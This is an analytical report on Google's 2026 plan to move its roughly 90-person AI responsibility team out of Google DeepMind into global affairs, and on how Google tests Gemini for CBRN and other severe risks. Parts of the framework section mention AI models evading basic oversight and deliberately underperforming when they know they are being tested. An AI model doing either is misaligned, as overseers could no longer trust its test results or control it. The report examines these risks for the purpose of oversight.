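# Concerns that moving Google's AI responsibility team into global affairs weakens independent oversight

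## The team, the transfer and the sources

In late August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Google DeepMind is the laboratory that develops Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose AI models. Global affairs handles the company's lobbying and public policy. The AI responsibility team tests Google's models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and studies how chatbots affect the people who use them. Some members of the team objected that they would lose independence and contact with the Gemini developers. Google denied that its safety work would suffer.

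Google announced the change internally by email. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, names Erin Woo as the *Journal* reporter who reviewed the email. The newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Accounts of the timing agree. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), published on 28 August, dates the transfer to early September, and Blueprint for Free Speech, evidently writing the same week, expected it "next week".

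It is less certain whether the team then moved, as neither Google nor any news report from September onwards appears to have confirmed it. The only later evidence is a job advertisement that Wilkins (2026) described on 20 October in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*. It sought specialists for a "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and high-yield Explosives team", which it placed at DeepMind, within a group named Responsible Development and Innovation. If this group is part of the AI responsibility team, then either the transfer had not reached it some seven weeks after the planned date, or the recruiters were still using an old description. If it is a separate group, the advertisement is irrelevant. There is no particular sign that Google dropped the plan, but it is safer to describe the transfer as announced than as completed.

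### Google DeepMind and global affairs

Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging the Brain team from Google Research with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Google presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Google DeepMind's main product is Gemini, which runs a chatbot app of the same name and the AI-written answers in Google's search engine. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, put the app's audience at more than 950 million people a month. (Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet; Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran the merged laboratory until August 2026.) A dangerous ability that testers miss in a Gemini model can therefore quickly reach a very large number of people.

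Google's global affairs division does more than the lobbying and public policy work that most accounts of the transfer describe. *Kent Walker*, a speaker's biography from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), lists content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance matters among the responsibilities of Walker, the division's president. He is also Alphabet's chief legal officer and company secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief’s Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026). So the head of the team's new division argues Google's case to governments, defends the company in legal disputes and answers for its compliance with the law.

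Well before the transfer, Walker supervised the writing of Google's 2018 AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it would and would not use AI, and later became chair of its AI Responsibility Council, according to GASA. An AI testing group would not be entirely out of place in global affairs. However, it is unclear from accounts of the transfer where in the division the team would sit. Working beside the compliance staff would be quite different from working beside the lobbyists, and nobody outside Google seems to know which the company intended.

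### What the team does and who stays behind

Blueprint for Free Speech relays the *Journal*'s report that the team tests AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the chatbots' psychological effects. Darth Sahara (2026) identifies the team's head as Helen King, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT.

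The first kind of work concerns CBRN risks, the risks that a model helps someone cause harm by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. Testing for them requires people who know the underlying science well enough to tell a useful answer from a plausible but worthless one. Google DeepMind's *Chemist* advertisement, for example, offers a twelve-month contract in Responsible Development and Innovation, designing and running safety evaluations and advising on safeguards. It describes the post as "pivotal in deciding when and how our most advanced AI systems are released". Recruiters tend to exaggerate a job's importance, so this is weak evidence of how much testers' findings affect release decisions, but it does indicate that Google wants the tests to inform them.

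The nuclear post that Wilkins described calls for a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience, along with a record of work with a US government laboratory. The person hired would assess how much a model could help with nuclear weapons proliferation, including fission and thermonuclear designs. Much of the knowledge needed for a realistic test is classified or subject to export controls, so a company cannot simply write it into a set of questions. The company therefore advertised for people who can develop "dual use science proxies for weapons topics", which are problems from open science that require similar skills. A model's success on these problems gives some indication of what it could do with actual weapons problems.

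No available source identifies Responsible Development and Innovation as King's team. The two descriptions overlap so heavily that the advertisements are probably a fair guide to the CBRN half of the team's work, but the match is an inference. None of the accounts names a particular study of chatbot users or gives the share of the 90 people who work on such studies.

The transfer did not cover everyone at Google DeepMind who works on safety. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that some members of the team asked to join research teams that were staying in the laboratory, and that Google refused. Only Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary on an aggregator site, specifies which safety groups would stay: those that work on model behaviour, privacy and security. This is a poor source for an important detail,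 but the detail is consistent with the other reports.

CBRN work may also be split between Google DeepMind and global affairs. DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations*, another job advertisement, describes a team that builds evaluations and safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, CBRN and conventional explosives, and harmful manipulation. The team also does red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find where its safeguards fail. It is unclear from the advertisement whether these engineers would stay in the laboratory. If they did, Google DeepMind would keep people who can test for CBRN risks even after King's group had left, and the practical loss to the laboratory would be smaller than the headlines suggested. The DIGITIMES headline, for instance, referred to the move of Google's "AI safety team", which is too broad on any of these accounts.

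### The reorganisation around the transfer

About three weeks before the *Journal*'s story, Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Pichai told staff that Hassabis would step down as chief executive to become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, but neither man mentioned the AI responsibility team.

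Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees saw the move from a chief executive to a senior vice-president as a further loss of influence for a unit that had once been independent. In *Fortune*'s *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that the parent company was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

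Journalists and employees offered several reasons why Google would want tighter control. The most concrete was the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google unveiled the model, then meant to be its strongest, in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month. By Nolan's count, it had missed three release dates by early August and was still in testing. Engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead. Departures made things worse. In one week of June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. On the day of the leadership change, Google also announced that Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company.

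Geography was another reason. When Google merged its two laboratories in 2023, the Brain researchers stayed in California and the DeepMind researchers in London, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Kavukcuoglu and the head of a key coding effort had both moved to Mountain View earlier in 2026. According to the same story, Google also needed results soon because it had pledged to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. In a statement reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu promised to operate "with absolute intention and velocity".

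Axios noted that Google did not attribute the leadership change to the delays, and Pichai's message presented it as a way to give Hassabis time for long-term questions. Even if the delays and departures explain the change at the top, they only partly explain the transfer of the AI responsibility team. A company in a hurry has an obvious motive to gather the people who build its main model in one place under one manager, but it is less obvious why it would move the people who test that model to another division. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the transfer as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google, and DIGITIMES describes it as part of a wider reorganisation in early September, which gives some reason to treat it as part of a larger programme. Google gave a different reason, saying it wanted to bring its responsibility teams closer together.

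In April 2024 Google moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as its *Building for our AI future* put it. At about the same time it moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in AI testing. It is not known how many of the people who joined DeepMind in 2024 were among the 90 due to leave in 2026. Anyone who argues for moving responsibility staff out of the laboratory has to address the fact that Google once treated closeness to the developers as a reason for putting them there.

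Relations between the laboratory's staff and the company were already poor. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. In May a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy. None of this directly concerned the AI responsibility team, but people who heard about the transfer had recently watched the company overrule its employees on how others might use its models, and they may have been readier than usual to suspect its motives.

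### How the story travelled

Nearly everything public about the transfer comes from the *Journal*'s article. Shopifreaks summarised it on 27 August and credited Woo. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, published its version the next day, with an opening summary that names no source. Quartz, a business news site, retold the *Journal*'s story, and Let's Data Science retold Quartz's. By 30 August, Darth Sahara was citing Let's Data Science as the source and crediting Quartz for the date of the transfer. A reader might mistake these pages for separate confirmations, but they add almost nothing to one another.

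Blueprint for Free Speech is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression and whistleblower protection. It publishes reports, makes policy submissions and awards prizes. It has an evident interest in employees who raise concerns about their employer. Its article relays what staff told the *Journal* or wrote on the message board, and credits the newspaper. There is no indication that the organisation itself spoke to members of the team. The article presents the transfer alongside other alarming news from that summer, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which was unrelated to Google's reorganisation.

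The retellings differ in small details. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that staff worried about their ability to "detect threats". DIGITIMES writes "cybersecurity threats", although none of these accounts lists cybersecurity among the team's duties. Shopifreaks says staff took their worries to managers, while Blueprint for Free Speech mentions only the message board. In each case, one outlet may have kept a detail from the *Journal* that the other dropped, or one may have paraphrased loosely.

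Although the accounts depend on a single newspaper, there is good evidence for the plan and the team's destination. Woo had the email, and Google defended the change in a statement without disputing that it was coming. The evidence about opinion inside the team is weaker. Message board posts come from whoever chooses to write, and the retellings refer to "some" or "several" members without giving a number, so the objectors could have been a handful of the 90 or most of them.

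## What staff feared and how Google answered

About three weeks before the *Journal*'s story, Google DeepMind staff learned that several nontechnical teams would move out of the laboratory and into Google's corporate reporting structure. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the all-hands meeting on 6 August, the day after the leadership change, where Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff about the move. They also said that day-to-day work at the laboratory would stay the same.

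Cai does not name the teams. "Nontechnical" is an odd word for a group that tests models for nuclear and biological risks, though an executive might have used it for everyone who does not build models. If the two leaders meant King's team, they presumably saw testing as separate from the technical work of making Gemini. Otherwise, they had either not yet decided to move the team or not yet told the whole laboratory. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes and the concerns of staff. Its first known public reply about the AI responsibility team came at the end of the month.

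### Google's statement and King's email

Google gave the *Journal* a short statement, which Blueprint for Free Speech reproduces. The company said that "many teams across Google work on AI safety and responsibility" and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google did not specify which other teams it meant. It most likely meant Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED report on an earlier reorganisation, places that group in the global affairs division. Google had already moved some responsibility staff there by April 2024. If Trust and Safety is still in the division, King's team would join colleagues who do related work, and the move would be less arbitrary than it first appears.

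Helen King gave more specific assurances in an internal email that Quartz reported. According to Darth Sahara, she said that the team's focus would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing infrastructure and its current number of staff. Publishing research externally would remain important, and the team would have support for it. King may have written this email to announce the transfer, in which case she was anticipating objections rather than replying to them.

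Darth Sahara's version is a third-hand, translated paraphrase. It is probably right about the subjects King covered, but it doesn't reliably show how firmly she committed Google to anything. Her exact words matter because "access to DeepMind" could mean that testers may still enter the building and talk to former colleagues, or that they will receive unfinished versions of Gemini and the developers' notes on training them.

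### Independence

According to Blueprint for Free Speech, members of the team were concerned that the move would "compromise the independence of their research". In the Shopifreaks item *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, Drecksler (2026) puts the objection more strongly, reporting that staff told managers the move will weaken their independence.

Neither account explains what the staff meant by independence. For a team like this one, it would normally mean being able to choose its questions, report its findings and get a hearing without pressure from people the findings may hurt. A bad result can delay a developer's release or undermine the case that lobbyists and company lawyers are making for Google. The staff had been working in the developers' laboratory and some wanted to stay there, so they were probably thinking of pressure from the lobbyists and lawyers.

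Neither Google in its statement nor King in her assurances, as relayed, mentioned independence. The closest assurances concern the team's focus and publication. If the team goes on studying the same subjects and publishing what it finds, it will keep much of what independence is supposed to protect. But King's assurances do not rule out the team losing control of its conclusions. A manager could, for example, leave the biological risk programme in place but ask the team to hold back a report until after a product launch, or to test only for the dangers that a regulator has asked about. King can also keep her assurances only as far as her own superiors allow, and none of the accounts names the person she will report to.

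### Sight of the developers' work

According to Blueprint for Free Speech, team members feared that the move would leave them seeing less of the Gemini developers' work, and that this could limit their ability "to ask the right research questions". Drecksler also reports this concern about access.

Suppose developers gave a new version of Gemini much more training in laboratory procedures, or connected it to software that designs molecules. A tester who knew this would write new tests for those abilities, but one who had access to the model and was not told this might rerun the previous year's tests, get reassuring results and never examine the ability that had changed. None of the accounts describes a real case in which contact with the developers led the team to a question it would otherwise have missed.

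King's promise of continued access is Google's most direct answer to any of the objections. Whether it is adequate depends on what she meant by access. Formal arrangements can guarantee that a team receives a model by a certain date, but they are less likely to reproduce what people learn informally by working in the same organisation, such as when a developer mentions that a model has become surprisingly good at something. Google justified its 2024 move in the opposite direction by citing closeness to model-building, but its 2026 statement instead cites closeness among the responsibility teams.

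The promise about computing infrastructure is valuable because testing a large model thoroughly means running it many thousands of times, and Google does not have computing power to spare. Cai reports that the company's supply of its own AI chips is constrained and that its cloud division and DeepMind have been at odds over how to share them. Without such a promise, a small team in a third division would be badly placed to compete for chips. Daily News also states that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, but its summary is anonymous and adds little confirmation. More computing power would not address the objectors' worry that they would fail to think of the right tests to run.

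### Detecting threats

Staff also feared that the move would make it harder for them to detect threats. DIGITIMES links this fear to new models in particular, which makes sense because testers depend much more on what developers tell them when a model is unreleased. Once a model has been on sale for months, testers also have earlier results and users' reports to guide them.

The secondhand accounts do not make clear whether staff saw weaker detection of dangerous abilities as a separate danger or as a result of the team having less contact with developers and less independence. Less contact could weaken detection if it led the team to ask worse questions, and less independence could do so if managers steered the team away from awkward subjects. The fear is hard to judge because none of the accounts describes a dangerous ability that the team caught because it was inside the laboratory, or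 one that it missed for lack of information.

Google's statement only partly answers this objection. The company expects the transfer to strengthen the teams' ability to "inform" safety, which mainly concerns what happens after a tester finds a problem. A team that works beside the people who set the rules for Google's products might well get its findings into those products faster, but this would not help with dangers that the tests missed. Google did not explain how the move would improve the tests themselves, and it gave no example of a finding that went unused because the responsibility teams were too far apart.

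### The refused transfers

Some members of the team asked to stay in Google DeepMind because the move alarmed them, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, and Google refused. Drecksler also reports the requests and refusals but gives no motive. Staff could have had other motives, since a researcher might prefer a laboratory to a corporate division for career reasons, regardless of the effect on safety testing. Neither account gives the number of requests or Google's reasons for refusing them.

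Even so, these requests are better evidence of strong feeling than the message board posts. An employee risks fairly little by complaining to colleagues, but one who asks to leave a team has to tell a manager, and may have to keep working under that manager if the request is refused. The requests suggest that at least some of the objectors were serious, though they do not show that the objectors were right about what would happen to the tests.

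King may have refused the requests to keep his promise to preserve the team's size and to protect the testing programme. If Google had let everyone who wished to stay in the laboratory do so, the team would have reached global affairs with fewer people and perhaps without some of its best specialists. The objectors could reply that people may still leave even if Google guarantees the number of posts. Only Daily News mentions fears that the transfer would lead to departures, but the fear is reasonable when Google has just refused these requests. Someone who can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work is hard to replace, and the team could fill its posts well before it recovered that knowledge. There is no report that anyone has resigned over the transfer.

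### The argument in premises

The accounts record a set of fears, not a worked-out argument. To get from those fears to the conclusion that the transfer weakens oversight of Gemini, one needs something like the following premises:

1. In global affairs, the team will see less of what the Gemini developers are doing. (Staff stated this.)
2. A team that sees less will choose its research questions less well and will therefore miss more threats. (Staff stated that their questions could suffer and that they might detect less. The link between the two is an inference.)
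3. The team's reporting line, which is the chain of managers who set its budget, priorities, pay and promotions, will run through global affairs. (This follows from the plan that Google announced.)
4. Global affairs has an interest in what the tests show, because alarming results make it harder to lobby for Google and to defend it in court. (The reader must supply this.)
5. Managers with such an interest will sometimes influence what the team studies or reports. (The reader must supply this.)
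6. The team was freer from harmful influence in Google DeepMind. (The reader must supply this.)
7. Nothing else, inside Google or outside it, will make up for what the team loses. (The reader must supply this.)

Therefore, oversight of the dangers of Gemini will be weaker.

Staff said that their independence would suffer, but none of the accounts includes their reasons. The most natural explanation relies on the premises about the interests and influence of global affairs. Most readers probably supply these premises without noticing, because nearly every description of global affairs mentions "lobbying".

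The objection contains two separate arguments, that the team will know less and that it will be less free to act on what it knows. The team may come under pressure over its reports even if King's promise of access holds, and it may lose touch with the developers even if global affairs never interferes with a report. To answer the objection fully, Google would therefore have to answer both arguments or show that some other check makes up for the loss.

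So far Google has mostly answered the argument that the team will see less after the move. King's promise of access contradicts that premise, at least if she meant access to the developers' work. Her promises on computing power and staffing address the risk that Google might cut the team's resources after moving it, which the objectors are not reported to have raised. Google's remark that many of its teams work on safety is somewhat relevant to whether anything else would make up for the loss, but the company did not say that any of those teams could take over tests that King's team could no longer do well.

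The largest gap in Google's answers concerns the new reporting line. The statement and King's relayed assurances leave out who will set the team's budget, who will decide on promotions, and whether the team can take a finding to senior executives if its own managers don't want to hear it. King's promises cover what the team will have when it arrives, but managers in a division that was not founded to test models will decide what it has a year later. Google could have offered protections, such as a budget that global affairs cannot cut or a right for King to report directly to Alphabet's board. It may have arranged some privately, but it has not announced any.

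Google has also not addressed the premise that global affairs has an interest in the results. In its basic form, this premise is hard to deny, since Alphabet's chief legal officer runs the division. But the division's interest is not necessarily in a reassuring result, because a lawyer may be very glad to hear of a danger before the public does. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an earlier review group, RESIN, joined global affairs in 2022, and some of its members feared that its work would tilt towards protecting Google. The worry therefore predates the 2026 transfer and has been held by people with direct experience of internal review, but this is not evidence that global affairs changed any of the group's findings.

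The comparison with Google DeepMind is perhaps the weakest of the unstated premises, because the laboratory was hardly a neutral place for testers. Cai reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged hundreds of employees at a town hall in April 2026 to make the laboratory move faster. A team that reports to the leaders of such a laboratory also answers to people with an interest in its results, because those leaders want to release the model. Google could have argued that the transfer frees the testers from this pressure, but it did not do so in the statement and assurances that have become public.

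The change of reporting line may also be smaller than it looks. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, describes Lue as Google DeepMind's "VP of Frontier AI Global Affairs", who oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. So at some point Google put safety and policy staff under the same executive within the laboratory. If King's team was in Lue's group before August 2026, its members already shared a senior manager with people who make Google's case to governments, and the transfer would extend an existing arrangement. The biography does not place her team there, and King, a vice-president herself, may have reported to someone else. Google could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the team's reporting line before and after the move.

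### Critics and defenders in public

The known critics of the transfer are unnamed employees. No outside researcher, campaign group or legislator appears to have criticised or defended it by name. Blueprint for Free Speech published the fullest account of the objections but did not give its own verdict. Its article cites a general warning from Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI is developing faster than people can control it, but does not connect this with Google's reorganisation.

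The critics' anonymity makes their claims harder to assess. An outsider cannot tell whether they run the CBRN tests, where losing contact with developers might matter most, or study how people use chatbots, which may depend less on knowing how the developers trained a model. An outsider also cannot ask them what access they would consider adequate. Their anonymity is not a reason to dismiss them, though, since employees who criticise their employer to a newspaper have obvious reasons to withhold their names.

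Google does not appear to have added to its statement since August. In September, Kareem Ayoub, Google DeepMind's vice-president of AI technical strategy, spoke about AI governance at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Ayoub says companies can fence AI in, like banks did*, reports that he cited Google's Frontier Safety Framework as part of the answer to controlling AI. The framework is the company's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what must follow when a test finds one. Ayoub also said that guardrails would need partnerships beyond technology companies, and he took questions about morale at DeepMind. The staff's objections concern the people who have to carry out the tests, rather than the rules Ayoub discussed.

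## How Google tests Gemini models for dangerous capabilities

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Ayoub cited in Amsterdam, contains most of Google's public commitments about what it will do before it releases a powerful model. Google published the first version in May 2024. The current one, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, about four months before the *Journal*'s story. The framework covers severe risks and, since April, some lesser ones that Google calls significant, while other policies cover problems such as abusive content. The procedure is fairly detailed, but Google uses "we" almost throughout, so readers seldom learn which team carries out a step.

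### Critical levels and alert thresholds

Google built the framework around critical capability levels. A critical capability level is a level of dangerous ability at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set one, Google works out the main ways in which a model could lead to such harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities the model would need. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels, which sit lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe. In simplified wording, Google defines the levels as follows:

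| Risk area | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | None | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
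| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Two levels: people have used it to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates; it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

Google assesses misuse risk by comparing what a person could do with a model's help to what the same person could do without generative AI. Reciting textbook facts about a pathogen counts for little, because a library offers the same facts, but guiding someone with modest money and training past the steps where attempts to misuse one usually fail would count for much more. Google does not put a number on "severe", and it concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so two competent testers could disagree about whether the same answers show a severe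 risk.

A model may improve between full assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses it, Google analyses the risk more closely, with inside and outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold instead. This is reasonable if the first threshold was badly placed, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by setting the next one closer to the critical level. Whoever makes that judgement therefore has a good deal of power over what happens after an alert.

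Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer on hard problems, had enough technical knowledge of CBRN subjects to count as reaching the alert threshold. Google released a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, three months later. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that this model had not reached the critical CBRN level, because its answers were accurate and sometimes usable but generally too incomplete to give much help to the people the level describes. Outsiders cannot reproduce such a result, since it depends on experts reading answers that Google has good reason to keep private. Its credibility therefore depends heavily on who the experts are and whether anyone pressures them.

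### Tests during development

Google starts assessing a model before it is finished, using checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages. After each round of post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a usable product, Google checks whether the model's abilities have changed enough to matter. These checks draw on the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.

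Google gives a new frontier model a full critical capability assessment before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningfully new or stronger abilities and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for thinking the model safe. Otherwise, Google can release the update after lighter tests, many of them automated. This saves a lot of work on trivial updates, but someone has to recognise which updates are significant, and that is easier for people who know how the developers trained them.

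Google calls the main tests in a full assessment early warning evaluations. Testers start from a specific threat, such as a small group trying to make a toxin, and measure how much the model could help. A determined attacker can connect the model to other software and let it work on a problem for a long time, so plain chat questions would often understate the danger. Google therefore tries to give the model similar tools and computing power during the test. To judge whether its models could speed up AI research, Google also looks at its own research progress. It reasons that no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to use the models this way, so it would notice such an effect in its own work.

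Google also tests for problems that nobody has thought to measure. Its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes a Content Adversarial Red Team that completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Team members imitate malicious users and improvise, across text, images, audio, video and AI agents. This is one of the few cases where Google names the team that carries out a testing step. The specialists' listed areas include child safety and content safety, so the total is not a count of CBRN tests.

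### Assurance evaluations

Developers who can see the questions in a safety test may train a model to do well on them, even without meaning to. The model then passes while remaining just as dangerous on questions outside the test. In its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google described its protection against this, a set of assurance evaluations. People outside the model development team run these tests to inform the decision on whether to release the model. They tell the developers the broad findings but withhold the individual questions, so the developers can fix a general weakness without training on the test.

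Google did not name the team that ran these evaluations. The obvious candidates are the AI responsibility team and the Responsible Development and Innovation group, which may be the same people. If King's team ran them, it was already separate from the Gemini developers when both worked in the same laboratory, and the transfer would widen that separation.

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's main safety policy, does not use the term "assurance evaluation", require testers to work outside the model team or mention withheld questions. Google may well continue all three practices, but it could end any of them without breaking or amending the policy. For anyone worried about the independence of the tests, that arguably matters more than the testers' move into global affairs.

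### External testers

Google also lets outsiders test its models. The framework commits it to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", but does not specify a minimum number of testers or a period of access. Google has done more than this wording requires. According to its February 2026 report, the company gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which it describes as independent evaluators.

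Outside testing could make up for some of the independence that staff feared losing, because Google managers do not decide the testers' promotions. But the testers still need Google to give them access to an unreleased model, and they usually see it late. Treating them as a replacement for a team that follows a model through its development would be unwise.

### Safeguards

If a model reaches one of the levels, Google applies two kinds of safeguard. One is security measures that stop thieves from copying or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the other protections. For all three critical misuse levels, Google recommends a standard it calls Security Level 2+, which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal or private groups.

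Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model. They include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, verifying users and paying people who report flaws. Google then tests how well these measures withstand attacks and estimates the remaining risk. If the model reaches a critical capability level, Google must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that this risk is acceptable.

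This estimate depends partly on what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. That reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every company used it, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest. Under the framework, safeguards should also be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Testers may know how much a model helps an attacker, but managers weigh that help against the value of a launch, and this step is the most exposed to commercial pressure.

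### Who approves a release

Under the framework, Google can release a model that has reached one of the levels to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not identify this function. The governance section added in April 2026 is a single paragraph that refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. It welcomes the tracked levels and the tighter security standard.

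The legal and compliance reviews are relevant to the transfer because global affairs handles both subjects, so people from that division probably had a say in releases well before August 2026. If so, lawyers were already involved in the process before the reorganisation, which put some of the people who produce the evidence into the same division as some of the people who review it.

For several years the best-known reviewing body was Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council. In early 2026, Google's website said the council evaluated research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles, and named Helen King and Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, as its co-chairs. The council's role was at one time more than advisory. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it gave guidance on the model's new abilities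 during development, reviewed the results of the assurance evaluations and made the release decision. The head of the AI responsibility team therefore helped lead the body that decided whether Google could release a model.

By February 2026, Google was describing the decision differently. It states in its progress report that "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum" approves model releases, while other forums and expert reviews cover the products built on them. The forum may have taken over the council's power, may act on the council's advice, or may be the same meeting under a new name. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which makes recommendations on the long-term effects of very advanced AI but does not approve launches.

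It is unclear whether King kept her seat on the Responsibility and Safety Council after the transfer. If she did, a member of global affairs would be co-chairing a review group inside Google DeepMind, and her team would still have a direct way to influence the laboratory's decisions. Without the seat, the team would have lost that direct influence. The seat may matter less than it once did. If Launch Review now makes the decisions, it matters more whether King or one of her staff sits on that forum, and Google has not said who its members are.

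The forum belongs to Google DeepMind. Unless Google has changed the arrangement again, the release decision stays in an organisation whose head, Kavukcuoglu, is also responsible for building Gemini, while King's team moves to another division. Testers there may find it easier to object to a launch, but they may also be more likely to miss the meeting about it.

### The safety reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

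Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the general public on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), about six weeks after the AI responsibility team was due to move into global affairs. The accompanying safety report allows a rough comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, while the team was still in the laboratory.

Google's disclosure of safety results had been poor, but it was already improving before the company moved the responsibility team. When Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in 2025, the model card came late and left out important safety results. Kevin Bankston, a specialist in AI governance, told *Fortune* that this suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but been holding back the results until the model left preview. Google published Gemini 3 Pro's model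 card and safety results at launch, and said in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card gave more information than earlier ones.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google covered three kinds of misuse (CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) as well as AI research. It also took what it called an exploratory approach to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same three kinds of misuse and groups AI research and misalignment under loss of control. Google did not drop any risk area after the transfer, and it made misalignment a major part of the report.

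The Argon report runs to more than 90 pages, about twelve of them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In those pages, Google assesses the model separately against the critical level and the new tracked level. It also considers whether the model realised it was being tested and deliberately did badly, because a model that hid its knowledge of pathogens would appear less dangerous than it is. A separate part of the report covers attempts to break the safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although models were automating some parts of it.

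Google DeepMind says on its safety page that such reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations. For CBRN that can hardly be literally true, because publishing every question and answer would help the people the tests are meant to stop. Longer reports give outside experts more reasoning to criticise, but Google still holds the underlying evidence.

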